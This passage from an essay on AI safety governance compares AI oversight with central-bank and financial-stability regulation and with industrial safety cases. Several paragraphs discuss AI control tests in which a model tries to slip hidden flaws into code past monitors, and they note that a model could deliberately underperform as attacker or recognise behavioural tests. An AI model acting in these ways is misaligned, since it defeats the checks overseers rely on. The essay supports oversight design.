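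The European Union's Code of Practice deals with unreliable estimates by requiring developers to apply safety margins when deciding whether a risk is acceptable (Apollo Research, 2026). If the limit is 1% and the estimate could be too low by a factor of five, the developer should approve only models with an estimated risk below 0.2%. The margin is a guess, but outsiders can at least see and dispute it.

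### Financial stability is a closer parallel

Central banks are also responsible for preventing financial crises, a job that resembles AI safety more than monetary policy does. Economists have no agreed measure of financial stability. Crises are rare, and a year without one may mean that banks are sound or that they are taking on too much debt without anyone noticing.

Proxies such as bank capital have misled regulators before. The British bank Northern Rock's regulator let it use its own risk models, which reduced the capital it had to hold. The bank then announced a dividend increase of about 30% in July 2007, and in September its depositors were queuing to withdraw their money.

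In *Unelected Power* (2018), Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, asked when a democracy should give decisions to officials whom politicians can't easily overrule. His conditions included that outsiders can monitor the goal, that public preferences about it are reasonably settled, that politicians would have trouble sticking to it themselves, and that the officials' tools are likely to work. The officials should not have to make large choices about who gains and who loses. He also wanted legislators to be able to supervise them and outside experts to be able to criticise them.

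Financial stability doesn't obviously meet the first condition. Tucker proposed giving officials a standard of resilience to meet. Politicians decide how severe a shock the financial system must withstand, and officials make sure that it can. Regulators can check this in advance with stress tests, which estimate what would happen to each bank in, for example, a deep recession with falling house prices.

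An AI safety body told only to keep models "safe" would fail Tucker's first condition. Nearly everyone wants to avoid a catastrophe, but people haven't agreed on how much progress they would give up to avoid one. Holding back a leading model can also move billions of dollars from one firm to another. Tucker was writing about public power, so a company can restrict itself without meeting his conditions. The conditions would matter more if a law made a committee's refusals binding.

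A resilience standard for AI would test safeguards against a stated attack. Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues did something like this in *AI Control* (2023). They assumed a powerful model was trying to slip hidden flaws into computer code, and measured how well a weaker but trusted model and a small amount of human checking caught them. A legislature or a board could require a developer's monitors to catch at least 95% of planted attempts. With 400 attempts, the measured catch rate would be accurate to within about two percentage points and could be ready in weeks.

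This seems the closest to a workable target, since it is clearly defined and an outside body could measure it often. But staff may learn what the planted attempts look like, and a real attack may be cleverer than anything the testers invent. A model playing the attacker might also deliberately do it badly. Outsiders would have to devise new attacks each time and keep them secret until the test, and the score would not measure dangers that nobody had thought of.

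### Arguments, reasons and dissent

When no numerical measure is adequate, an overseer can ask the developer for a safety case. The developer states a claim, such as "this model can't cause a catastrophe when staff use it for research", and breaks it into smaller claims with evidence for each. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil platforms after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The operator must convince the regulator that a platform is safe, rather than wait for an inspector to find problems.

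*Safety Cases* (Joshua Clymer and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds of argument that an AI model is safe. A developer might argue that its model is incapable of causing a catastrophe, that controls would stop it, or that it can be trusted not to try. The first argument becomes harder to make as models improve, and the last depends heavily on behavioural tests that models may recognise as tests. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are also weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

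A safety case can become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had missed the hazard that destroyed it and had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades.

Anthropic's arguments about misalignment carry a similar danger. For each new model, the company describes what has changed since the last assessment. thezvi likes this approach but fears that the company could rely on an argument for too long, because each change looks too small to overturn it. For Mythos 5.2, the company accepted that the model's greater capabilities had weakened several of its claims, but kept its conclusions because other evidence also supported them. A developer could guard against this danger by writing down, before it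 tests a model, which results would overturn its argument. That would restore some of the discipline Anthropic gave up when it dropped pre-specified tests, and the company could still add better tests later.

When a developer publishes the reasons for a safety claim, other people can find the weak steps in its argument. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by the company's models was very low. Anthropic also published two reviews of the report, one by two of its own staff and one by METR. Readers could use these to assess the argument without simply trusting the company or repeating all its work.

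Dissent within a committee is informative too. The Bank of England publishes how each member of its Monetary Policy Committee voted on interest rates. A safety committee could publish its members' votes on releases, after a delay if necessary to protect secrets. Members could also record forecasts that can soon be checked, such as whether outsiders will break a model's safeguards within three months. After 50 such forecasts, the people who appoint the members would have a fair idea of whose judgement to trust about ordinary failures, though much less idea of whose to trust about catastrophes.
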